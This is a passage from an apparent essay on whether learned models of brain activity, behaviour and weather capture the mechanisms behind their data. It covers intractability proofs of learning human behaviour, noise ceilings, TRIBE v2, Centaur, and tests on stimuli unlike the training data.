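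A forecaster also has to know which variables make up the state. In 1981 Floris Takens showed that past values of a single measured quantity can be enough to reconstruct the state of a deterministic system, up to a smooth distortion. Hosni and Vulpiani warn that in practice the method fails above five or six dimensions, and that its users must know beforehand that the system is deterministic. For example, a standard calculation on the monthly sunspot record gives a dimension of 2.26, as if a few variables controlled the Sun's activity. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers claimed that a simple system of equations described this activity, but they later withdrew the claim. When Popovich made forecasts from earlier parts of the record that resembled the latest part, they were only 1.2 times as accurate on the real record as on randomised copies, compared with 3.9 times for a chaotic laser.

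These long waits apply to forecasters who only look up past cases. Popovich fitted a linear model to the reconstructed states of Lorenz's system and used it in a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate of the state with each new measurement. The filter's correction rule settled to within one part in a thousand after 54 steps and one part in a million after 107. Finding a past state that matched the current one to one part in a million would take a record of about two trillion steps. Popovich acknowledges that these precisions are not quite comparable, because the filter's is an error in the correction rule and the other is a distance between states. Chaos also still limits how far ahead the filter can forecast.

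Hosni and Vulpiani go too far in concluding that a forecaster without a theory has to rely on past states that match the present one. The machine-learned weather models that Serre and Pavlick mention learned from a few decades of data, in which the atmosphere as a whole never came close to repeating itself. The models must use more limited regularities. One is probably that air behaves in similar ways in many places, so one day's map contains thousands of examples. But theory also contributed to these models, because meteorologists use physics-based models to fill gaps in the historical data.

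### Whether anyone can learn human-like behaviour from records

Finding a candidate that fits the examples takes computation that the formula for the number of examples does not count. With 2^100 candidates, a computer that checked a billion every second could take 40 trillion years to check them all. Krioukov makes a similar point informally in *Brain theory*. He thinks that someone who knew little physics but had full observations of a double pendulum would find it nearly impossible to work out its simple laws quickly.

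van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that, for human behaviour, the search is intractable. This means that no method can always finish in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, and has to find a program A no longer than a given limit K.

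The standard for success is very low. For each situation s, the set B_s contains the human-like behaviours, and B contains all possible behaviours. With some non-negligible probability, Dr. Ingenia has to find a program for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the score from choosing at random. The extra amount ε(n) can be tiny, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.

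The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, along with a promise that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

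Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. A solver could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all fail to beat chance, almost certainly no perfect program exists. The solver would have a fast and reliable method for an intractable problem, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

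The conclusion assumes that no computer, even one that makes random choices, can quickly solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Experts widely believe this but have not proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best decoys, whose errors nobody can keep small. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because combining the pieces would be intractable too.

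Guerzhoy's objection in *Barriers*, also published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026, concerns the distribution 𝒟. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, 𝒟 describes human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. A method might work on everything people do and still fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. Such a method could not be used to solve that problem, so there would be no contradiction.

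Guerzhoy shows that nothing in the proof depends on human behaviour. If it were sound, it would also rule out learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, which networks have learned to do. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The error is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is hard. A particular logic puzzle, for example, can be easy even though the general class of such puzzles is hard.

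The low standard for success strengthens this objection. Language models predict what people write next far better than chance, often from thousands of words of context, and Centaur predicts people's choices in experiments. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that success is possible in trivially simple situations, but predicting from thousands of words of context is not one of them.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes hard cases, since people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including cryptographic ones designed to be impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy replies that such a procedure might be easy to learn if the data included the written steps, and that without them the task would be unnatural, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret key. A repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and an account of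 inductive bias, since a learner may happen to suit human data. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

The proof establishes that no fast method can learn from every source of data that a short program could explain. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists already knew similar results. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the proof leaves open how well a particular learner suits a particular source, but the obstacle here is computing time, and it remains even when a short, perfect program exists.

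Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an objection from evolution. If human language came from a physical process on Earth, then either it was an exponentially unlikely accident, because no physical process could produce it in a reasonable time, or the assumption about hard problems is false. The objection in *Barriers* implies a third possibility, that the general problem is hard but the case evolution solved was not.

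The evolutionary objection is effective against the broad claim in the abstract of *Reclaiming AI*, that creating human-like cognition is intractable. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from behavioural data, because evolution selected organisms in their surroundings over billions of years rather than fitting a model to records of human behaviour.

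## Models fitted to recordings of brains and behaviour

Worst-case proofs don't show how fitted models perform on the data that laboratories collect. Since 2025, several teams have published very large models of brain activity or human choices. Most researchers who model brain recordings follow similar steps.

### From stimulus to score

Researchers first choose stimuli and set some aside to test the model. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, for example, the team showed tens of thousands of natural images to six mice and recorded 29,608 cells in the primary visual cortex. They used a two-photon microscope, which detects light from a protein that glows when a cell is active. They set aside 500 images for the test and showed each one ten times. They then dropped the cells that did not respond reliably to these images, so the score covers only the remaining 14,504, about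 half of those recorded.

The next step is to turn each stimulus into a list of numbers, called features. The brightness of each pixel is a poor choice, because the same object produces quite different pixels when it moves or the light changes. Researchers therefore often feed the stimulus to a network that engineers trained for another task, such as naming the objects in photographs, and use the activity of its units as features. They leave the network as it is and fit a simple mapping from the features to each cell:

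predicted response of cell i = w_i·h(s) + b_i.

Here h(s) is the list of features for stimulus s, w_i is a list of weights, one for each feature, and b_i is a constant. When the recordings come from a brain scanner, i is a small patch of brain instead of a cell. The model must also allow for the slow change in blood flow that the scanner detects, which peaks about five seconds after the stimulus.

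Finally, the researchers predict the responses to the stimuli they kept back and calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The measure ignores scale, so a model that predicted every response at twice its real strength would still score 1.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a cell's response varies each time an animal sees the same image. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variation.

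Suppose part of a cell's response depends on the image and has a variance of 16 across images. The rest is random noise with a variance of 36. The researchers show each test image four times and average the four responses, which reduces the noise variance to 36/4 = 9. The averages then have a variance of 16 + 9 = 25. A perfect model would exactly predict the part that depends on the image, and its correlation with the averages would be √(16/25) = 0.8. If a real model has a raw score of 0.6, its corrected score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

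The researchers cannot observe the 16 and the 36 separately, but they can measure the variance of single responses, which is 16 + 36 = 52, and the variance of the averages, which is 25. With N presentations of each image, the ceiling is

√[(N·V_average − V_single) / ((N − 1)·V_average)] = √[(4·25 − 52)/(3·25)] = 0.8.

The correction makes different experiments easier to compare. The same model would have a raw score of about 0.51 with two presentations of each image and about 0.73 with 36, but its corrected score would be 0.75 in both cases. However, the formula treats everything that changes between presentations as noise, including shifts in the animal's attention that a better model might predict. The ceiling also applies only to the test stimuli, so a model could reach it and still make wrong predictions for other stimuli.

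### The mouse visual cortex

The mouse model that Serre and Pavlick discuss departs from the usual steps because its makers trained the feature network on brain recordings too. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 cells in the visual cortex of 14 mice. Each mouse watched natural videos with its head fixed but could walk on a treadmill.

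The model has four parts. The first uses the position of the pupil to work out what image reached the retina, and the second tracks the mouse's state from its running speed and the size of its pupil. The third, called the core, is a large network that turns the video into features. The last part assigns each cell a location in the image and 512 weights, and predicts the cell's activity from the features at that location.

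Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 cells in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, every model's median corrected score on new natural videos passed 0.65. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

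The team also tested the models on stimuli unlike any in the training videos, such as flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video were enough for a median score above 0.55, while the single-mouse models again needed more than an hour. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary held-out test because the models were not fitted to stimuli of this kind, just as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations were not fitted to the speed of an impulse. The team then measured which orientation each cell preferred, both in the mice and in the model. Among the 11 percent of cells with the strongest preferences, the two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees.

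The most surprising result is that the model's weights partly predict a cell's shape. Other researchers had mapped part of one mouse's visual cortex with an electron microscope and sorted its excitatory cells by shape into 11 types. Wang and colleagues identified a cell's type from its 512 weights alone with 32 percent accuracy, averaged across the types, compared with 9 percent by chance. Deeper cells give noisier recordings, which could explain part of this accuracy, but the weights improved the identification even when the team accounted for depth. The model had therefore captured something about the cells beyond the responses used to fit it. The result shows that cells of different shapes tend to respond differently, but it doesn't show how the circuit works.

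The team attributes most of the gain in accuracy to the larger data set. Removing the part that tracks eye position lowered the score by only 2.3 percent, and removing the part that tracks the mouse's state lowered it by 2.8 percent. The details of the network may not matter much either. An *Author Correction* (2026) changed the description of the network in several places, for example to explain that each prediction is an average over four parallel versions, but left the results unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that the model covers only parts of the visual system in mice that watch passively.

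### TRIBE v2

No one can record tens of thousands of individual cells in healthy people, so the largest models of the human brain rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI activity across the whole brain from video, sound and text. D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues took features from three existing networks, one for each kind of input, and trained another network to combine them and predict the scans (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026).

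The team describes its data as over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. It trained the main model on only 451.6 of those hours, from 25 people, and used the other 666.1 hours, from 695 people, to test the model on new participants. On the test data set where the model did best, the correlation between its predictions and the average response of 176 people was close to 0.4, about twice the correlation between a typical participant's own scan and the average of the others.

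TRIBE v2 can beat a real person's scan in this comparison partly because a single scan is very noisy, while the model's prediction has no noise. The score of 0.4 is a raw correlation, not corrected for noise. If differences between people average out like random noise, a rough calculation from these figures puts the noise ceiling for the average of 176 people at about 0.94. The corrected score would then be only about 0.42, so the model misses much of what the participants' responses have in common.

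d'Ascoli and colleagues also ran classic experiments on the model. They presented images of faces, places, bodies and written characters for one second each, and the model predicted extra activity in the areas that neuroscientists already associate with each category. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) points out that still images are well outside the model's training data, because the training videos contained natural motion. The result is therefore more impressive than a held-out test on more videos. But the experiments had known answers, and the agreement was in which areas respond, which is easier to get right than how strongly each responds.

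Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a digital twin of human neural activity that lets scientists test theories without human subjects. A digital twin usually models a particular brain or brain area, whereas TRIBE v2 by default predicts a population's average response. d'Ascoli and colleagues can adapt it to one person using up to an hour of that person's fMRI scans. They acknowledge the more basic limit that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not produce behaviour. fMRI is also too slow to show the millisecond timing of nerve impulses.

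Accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of data per person, so each doubling of the data raised it by about the same amount. It was still rising when the team ran out of data.

### Centaur and its smaller successors

Centaur predicts behaviour instead of brain activity. Its makers started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights (Oh and Gobet, 2026, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with each participant's choices in order, and trained the model to predict the next choice. This collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task, and it also predicted choices in some tasks it was not trained on.

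The score for such a model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of these choices a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69, and one that gives each of them 60 percent scores 0.51.

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on the same data. Their copy of Centaur scored 0.524 on new participants, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 59 percent. Training on human choices improved the score of a model with only 0.6 billion weights from 0.731 to 0.528. A model more than twenty times larger scored only 0.019 better. Adding participants helped less with each doubling of the data.

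Eight models that had scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 experiments outside Psych-101, where the largest in each family did best. On these experiments, only three of the fourteen models beat a 14-billion-weight language model that had received no training on human choices, although all fourteen beat it on Psych-101. The test on new participants had therefore made the models look much more alike than they were. Later studies tested Centaur on altered instructions and found more specific failures.

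Oh and Gobet do not regard these models as theories of the mind, because the models specify no mechanism. They suggest using them to estimate the noise ceiling for behaviour, which is how much of it any model could predict. Researchers can estimate noise in a mouse's responses by showing it the same image ten times, but people remember an experiment, so repeating it would change their choices. A flexible model trained on many people can provide an estimate instead, which indicates how much a psychological theory could still improve. Psychologists have used a network in this way to find faults in a theory of how people plan moves in a board game.

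Such an estimate is a minimum. If several models reach the same score, at least that much of the behaviour is predictable, but a different method might predict more. Oh and Gobet acknowledge this, and they trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

### What recording equipment can capture

The available recordings still cover only a small part of most brains. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, calcium imaging, the method Wang and colleagues used, can now cover nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, or about a million cells in the cortex of a mouse, which has roughly 70 million neurons. Calcium imaging is too slow to separate individual impulses. Voltage imaging is fast enough but reaches only tens of thousands of cells, and electrodes reach several thousand. No one has simultaneously recorded every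 impulse from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal.

More complete recordings would not remove the problem of identifiability. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence chosen cells and observe the effects. They distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary does not mention, it would probably make one up.

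Several groups are nevertheless collecting much more data. Stanford researchers announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project in November 2026 and plan about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. That is around 140 hours per person, compared with about 18 for the people whose scans trained TRIBE v2. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten campaigns, each covering a different area of mental function. Participants will have high-resolution fMRI, which locates activity to the millimetre, and magnetoencephalography, which times it to the millisecond. The researchers intend to release the data, test their model on held-back conditions and other laboratories' data, and compare it with simpler models. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes a separate effort that trains models with about a billion weights on animals' neural activity,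 behaviour and visual input.

The Digital Brain team hopes that a model that has to match both kinds of scan and behaviour will predict brain activity in finer detail than either scan can measure, perhaps as fine as recordings from inside the brain. Kalman's result shows why this could fail. Several patterns of fine activity may produce the same scans, in which case the model's inductive bias determines which one it predicts. Recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons could help test this hypothesis.

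### Letters and sounds

A high score is hard to interpret even where the recordings are good. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, gives an example from her research. Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in parts of the auditory cortex that process basic features of speech. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so the model's information about letters helps predict activity in the auditory cortex, which tracks the sounds.

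Suppose the number of letters in a word has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of sounds, and the number of sounds has a correlation of 0.5 with the activity of some patch of auditory cortex. If letters are related to the activity only through the sounds, a model that counts letters will score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, almost as well as one that counts sounds. More speech of the same kind would not separate the two models, but a researcher could do so by choosing unusual words, such as "though", which has six letters and two sounds, and "box", which has three letters and four sounds.

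Toneva's group changed the language model instead of the words. When they disrupted the model's information about word length, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. This is good evidence that the model had scored highly because it represented word length. But Toneva says they noticed the problem only because scientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In less familiar brain areas, nobody would know which coincidence to look for.

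Toneva therefore proposes treating AI models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies, which scientists must study before they can learn from them. Her group also trains language models further on brain recordings, a method she calls brain-tuning. The tuned models better predict new people's responses to new stories, and they draw on more than word length. The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026) objects that using the term for AI models may distort funding priorities and ignores what scientists can infer from the shared evolutionary history of living things.

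### Contravariance theory

Some researchers believe that matches between networks and brains are more informative than Toneva's example suggests. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) starts from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. A brain and an artificial network that solve the same hard task should therefore resemble each other internally.

Yamins and Nayebi point to two regularities. Networks that do better at tasks such as recognising objects generally predict brain activity better too, without being trained to. The early layers of a network also tend to match early areas of the visual cortex, and later layers later areas. There would be no reason to expect this order if the networks succeeded only because they have so many features. However, they also mention that untrained networks with random weights often predict brain activity well above chance, so part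 of a network's score can come from its design.

Their theorems concern two networks of similar design. Two layers are weakly aligned if, for every input, the activity of each unit in one equals a weighted sum of the activities of units in the other, plus a constant. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from scale. The usual method of fitting brain data tests only for weak alignment, because it predicts each cell's activity from a weighted sum of many units.

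Under certain conditions, weak alignment in two successive layers implies strong alignment, meaning that the networks' individual units match. In many networks, a unit passes on its input if the input is positive and gives 0 otherwise, so a graph of its output bends at 0. Suppose network A has two units with inputs z₁ and z₂, and network B has two units with inputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. These inputs are weakly aligned, since either pair can be calculated from the other as weighted sums. If z₂ is held at 1 while z₁ varies, the outputs of network A bend where z₁ is 0, but those of network B bend where z₁ is −1 and where it is 1. A weighted sum of outputs cannot move a bend, so the two networks cannot also be weakly aligned in the next layer.

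The argument applies only to units that the network actually uses for the task. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, in a pair of networks weakly aligned in two adjacent layers,

share of matched units ≥ m/d,

where d is the number of units in the first network's layer and m is the smallest number with which any network of that design could solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, then at least 80 percent of the units match. If five would be enough, the theorem guarantees only 5 percent. Other theorems imply that if two minimal networks are weakly aligned in their last layer, they are aligned in all the earlier layers too.

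The networks must be minimal because, without that condition, two systems can behave identically and still differ inside, like the machines with two-position and four-position wheels. No one has shown that a brain is a minimal solution to anything, and evolution may have left it with many redundant parts. It is also unclear which task the visual cortex solves, or whether it solves only one. The theorems also assume that alignment is exact or nearly so, whereas TRIBE v2's best group score is about 0.4.

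Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains probably have to converge. Their theorems support the weaker conclusion that a close match is good evidence of similar internal structure if both systems are efficient solutions to the same hard task. Predicting text and hearing speech are different tasks, so Toneva's text model is consistent with this conclusion. The model also illustrates that a score alone does not show whether two systems meet the condition.

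### The debate over scale

On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body. They planned to continue the debate four days later at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that more data will keep improving the models, so the answers also matter to funders.

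The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* argues that findings from small, tightly controlled experiments are unlikely to generalise, because nobody can control every variable that affects a brain. It applies Sutton's lesson from AI to neuroscience and recommends training very large models on data pooled across laboratories, tasks and species. It cites protein folding as a similarly complex problem on which this approach succeeded.

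Hodgkin and Huxley succeeded using the voltage clamp, which is highly artificial, so the argument about experiments is too strong. The comparison with protein folding is more helpful for prediction than for explanation, because a program can predict a protein's final shape without describing how it folds.

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives a better reason to expect pooled data to help. Much of what a brain area does appears in patterns of activity shared by many cells. These patterns are similar across different samples of cells from one area, and across different animals performing the same task. A model trained on several animals can learn the shared patterns once, and then needs only a little data to work out how a new animal's cells relate to them. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues. The shared patterns are also a finding about brains that someone could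 test without a large model.

The same article expresses doubt that people will be able to understand the resulting models. In its example, Newton's laws give a short explanation of why people on a spinning chair speed up when they pull in their arms, but there may be no such short description of what a large model has learned. The model might resemble the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was as large as the empire it showed and therefore useless. Some researchers have begun to test whether they can extract something shorter from a fitted model. Even a model that nobody understands could be useful in medicine, for example to choose which cells to stimulate.

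It is also hard to predict how far scaling will go. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (August 2026) reviewed forecasts that neuroscientists published in 2014 and concluded that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology.

An animal's actions change what it senses next. When a mouse turns its head, the image on its retina moves, and its brain has to account for both the movement and the new image. Fixing the mouse's head and choosing the video it watches breaks this feedback loop, so the recordings contain few cases in which the loop matters. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* argues that a model that predicts neural activity does not by itself explain how behaviour arises from the interaction of brain, body and surroundings. The group proposes models that contain a controller with goals, a body to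 act through, and parts that biologists can identify.

In principle, a large enough data set could include the effects of the body without a separate model of it. *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that the amount of data required would probably be impractical, because the effects depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole life. But modelling the body makes an already difficult problem larger. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* favours including the body, but raises the question of how urgent it is to connect a model of the bladder to a model of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Researchers have published realistic models of the bodies of rats, mice and flies, though most are still basic. The first campaign of the Stanford project takes a smaller step. Its participants will direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what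 they saw and heard, so the recordings will include some of what people do as well as what they perceive.

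## Tests on cases unlike the recorded ones

Even the largest planned recordings will cover only a small part of what a person could see or do. Several teams have therefore tested fitted models on cases unlike those used to fit them. Accuracy should drop little on such cases if a model has captured how the system works, but may drop a great deal if it has captured only regularities in the recorded data.

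### Images on which two models disagree

If two models label ordinary photographs almost perfectly, testing them on more ordinary photographs will rarely show which is closer to human vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners mostly photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that detected only the type of camera would mostly give the same answers as a person, but for different reasons.

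Golan and colleagues built images on which two networks disagree. Suppose they want one that network A reads as a 7 and network B reads as a 3. They start with random noise and keep adjusting the pixels to raise the score

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains a 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if all four are. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, then c is 0.8. The team aimed for at least 0.75. Whatever people see in such an image, they cannot agree with both networks.

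The team made these images for every pair among nine networks that recognise handwritten digits. Thirty people viewed 720 of them and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. Some images looked meaningless to people, although both networks confidently classified them as digits. The network that best predicted the ratings overall had learned what images of each digit look like, whereas most of the others had learned only to assign labels. The label-only networks did better on the ordinary digits alone. None of the nine reached the noise ceiling. In a second experiment, with small photographs of animals and vehicles, the network that predicted ratings best overall was again not the best on ordinary images.

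These networks are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about newer ones. The method is more important, because it lets researchers test fitted models severely without a theory of vision. But it only compares models that already exist.

### Images that a model cannot tell apart

Any system that recognises objects has to ignore some differences, such as a change in lighting, but it can ignore too much. A program that measured only average brightness could not distinguish a photograph from a plain grey card of the same brightness. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find out what a network ignores. They record the activity that a photograph produces at one stage of the network, then adjust an image of random noise until it produces nearly the same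 activity. The network's later stages respond to the resulting image, called a model metamer, as they do to the photograph, so the network gives both the same label.

If the network discarded only what people ignore, people would recognise the metamer too. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. People easily recognised metamers from the networks' early stages but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The first five networks tested included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. Five more networks, trained on larger sets of images, gave similar results, as did two trained to recognise spoken words.

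People's failure to recognise a metamer shows that a network can predict brain responses to photographs well while discarding information that people need. The network may still be useful as a model of the brain, since nobody meets such images in daily life. Other networks usually also failed to recognise the metamers that people could not, which suggests that much of what each network ignores is specific to that network and that the task does not require ignoring it.

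### Predicting the brain's response to new kinds of image

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, measured how much accuracy models of brain recordings lose on unfamiliar images. They recorded from the visual cortex of seven monkeys that looked at 8,233 photographs. They ranked the photographs by a simple property, such as colour saturation, fitted models to the lower three quarters, and tested them on the top quarter. For comparison, they also held out a random quarter.

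The team used eight existing networks as sources of features. In the best case, CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, kept 66 percent of its ordinary score on the photographs with the highest colour temperature. In the worst case, another network kept 20 percent on the most saturated photographs. The scores are squared correlations, so the correlations themselves fell to about 81 and 45 percent of their ordinary values, respectively. These losses are large for such a small change, since the test images were still photographs of everyday things.

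Madan and colleagues also measured how far each test image was from its nearest neighbour in the fitting set. Models did worse when this distance was larger, as expected from the mathematical bound on error under distribution shift. But the rank correlation between distance and score was only −0.45, so a researcher could use the distance as a warning but not to predict how badly a particular model will fail.

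Models can lose more accuracy when the images are not photographs. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) fitted models to recordings from an intermediate visual area in three monkeys as they viewed computer-drawn objects on natural backgrounds. They then tested the models on abstract patterns made by an algorithm. With features from one standard network, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was above 0.6 at 85 percent of recording sites for new images of objects, but at only 38 percent for the patterns. Ren and Bashivan also compared 38 networks and found that being good at recognising objects in unusual images did not make a network better at predicting brain cells' responses to images outside the fitted range.

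Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, ran a similar test on people. Eight volunteers who had already viewed thousands of natural scenes in a scanner returned to view 284 artificial images, including upside-down scenes, line drawings, single words and spiral stripes. Models fitted to their responses to the natural scenes explained about 40 percent of the explainable variation for altered scenes, comparable to the models' score on natural scenes, but only 13 percent for the spirals.

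The artificial images also showed differences between models that had looked similar. On new natural scenes, an older network, AlexNet, predicted early visual areas slightly better than a more modern one, and the modern one predicted later areas slightly better, with differences of at most 10 percentage points. On the artificial images, the modern network was better in both, by up to 25 points. In a control experiment, Gifford and colleagues took the fitting and test data from different scanning sessions. The score on natural scenes fell by 6.5 points, while the score on artificial images hardly changed, so part of the original natural-scene score had come from peculiarities of the session.

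The most favourable result comes from the mouse model of Wang and colleagues. Its squared score on striped patches was roughly 70 percent of its squared score on natural videos. This figure is only loosely comparable with those for the monkey models, because the two mouse scores come from models fitted to different amounts of data. For cells that responded strongly to dots in one place, the model typically located that place to within about two degrees of the visual field. Newer models can therefore generalise better than the older results suggest. But the new stimuli all appeared on the same kind of screen, in front of a mouse whose head was fixed.

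### The Algonauts films

*The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) presents a competition to predict brain scans of people watching films with sound and speech. Competitors fitted their models to scans of four people who had watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films. The organisers first tested the models on a seventh season. They based the final ranking on material that Gifford and colleagues say differed in genre, language, music, visual style and emotional tone. It included a silent Charlie Chaplin film, the Japanese animation *Princess Mononoke* and a French-language children's programme.

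The first version of TRIBE, the predecessor of the Meta model described earlier, won with an average correlation of about 0.21. An improved version of the runner-up, VIBE, also scored 0.21 on these films, compared with 0.32 on the new season of *Friends*. Its squared correlation on the films was about 43 percent of that on *Friends*. Neither figure is corrected for noise, so some of the difference could come from weaker or noisier brain responses to the unfamiliar films. The entries still predicted part of the brain responses to every kind of film, including one without speech.

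### Centaur with its instructions changed

Marcel Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, tested it on new tasks from the start. They changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, extended a gambling task from two options to three, and added logical reasoning problems, which they had left out of its training data. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the language model it was built from in all three tests.

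Critics suspected that Centaur was using a shortcut. Each of the 160 experiments in the training data has its own wording and patterns of choice, so a model might predict the next choice from earlier ones without using the description of the task. In 2025, Xie and Zhu removed almost everything from the text except a participant's past choices, and Centaur kept most of its accuracy. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur largely continued to predict the choices that people had made under the original instructions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas most people manage about seven.

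Centaur's makers have since collected a data set 3.5 times as large, which includes the new experiments on which smaller copies of the model did much worse. The most detailed answer to the charge of a shortcut comes from Oh and Gobet, who did not work on the original model. Xie and Zhu, and Liu and Ding, had each examined only four experiments. Oh and Gobet removed information in steps from 27 experiments and gave the results to eight of their smaller models. They measured how much of the learned information each model kept:

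R = (ln k − loss with information removed)/(ln k − original loss).

Here k is the number of possible answers and ln k is the loss from giving each one equal probability. With two answers, ln k is 0.69. If removing information raised the loss from 0.50 to 0.53, R would be about 0.84.

| Text given to the model | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with details of what people saw and were told replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
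| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

On average, then, past choices alone are not enough, and the critics' strongest result does not extend beyond the few tasks they chose. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task with independent trials, but it did change them in one where each question depended on the previous answer.

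The negative values complicate this defence, because a model that merely lacked information could score zero by guessing evenly. A score below zero means the model confidently predicted wrong answers. Text in which every stimulus is "a shape" is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the collapse may be due to its strangeness rather than the missing details.

The criticism about instructions still holds, because removing them reduced performance only slightly in the new study too. A likely reason is that the instructions for each experiment in the training data almost never varied. A model could work out the task from the trials, so training did little to teach it how people respond when only the instructions change. Oh and Gobet also point out that no one has tested whether such models work in conditions that lead to more extreme outcomes than any in the training data.

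### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters have run that kind of test to compare learned models with physics-based ones. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. They also contain fitted formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as cloud formation, so they are not pure theory. Learned models predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in about four decades of past weather. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based model on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast time.

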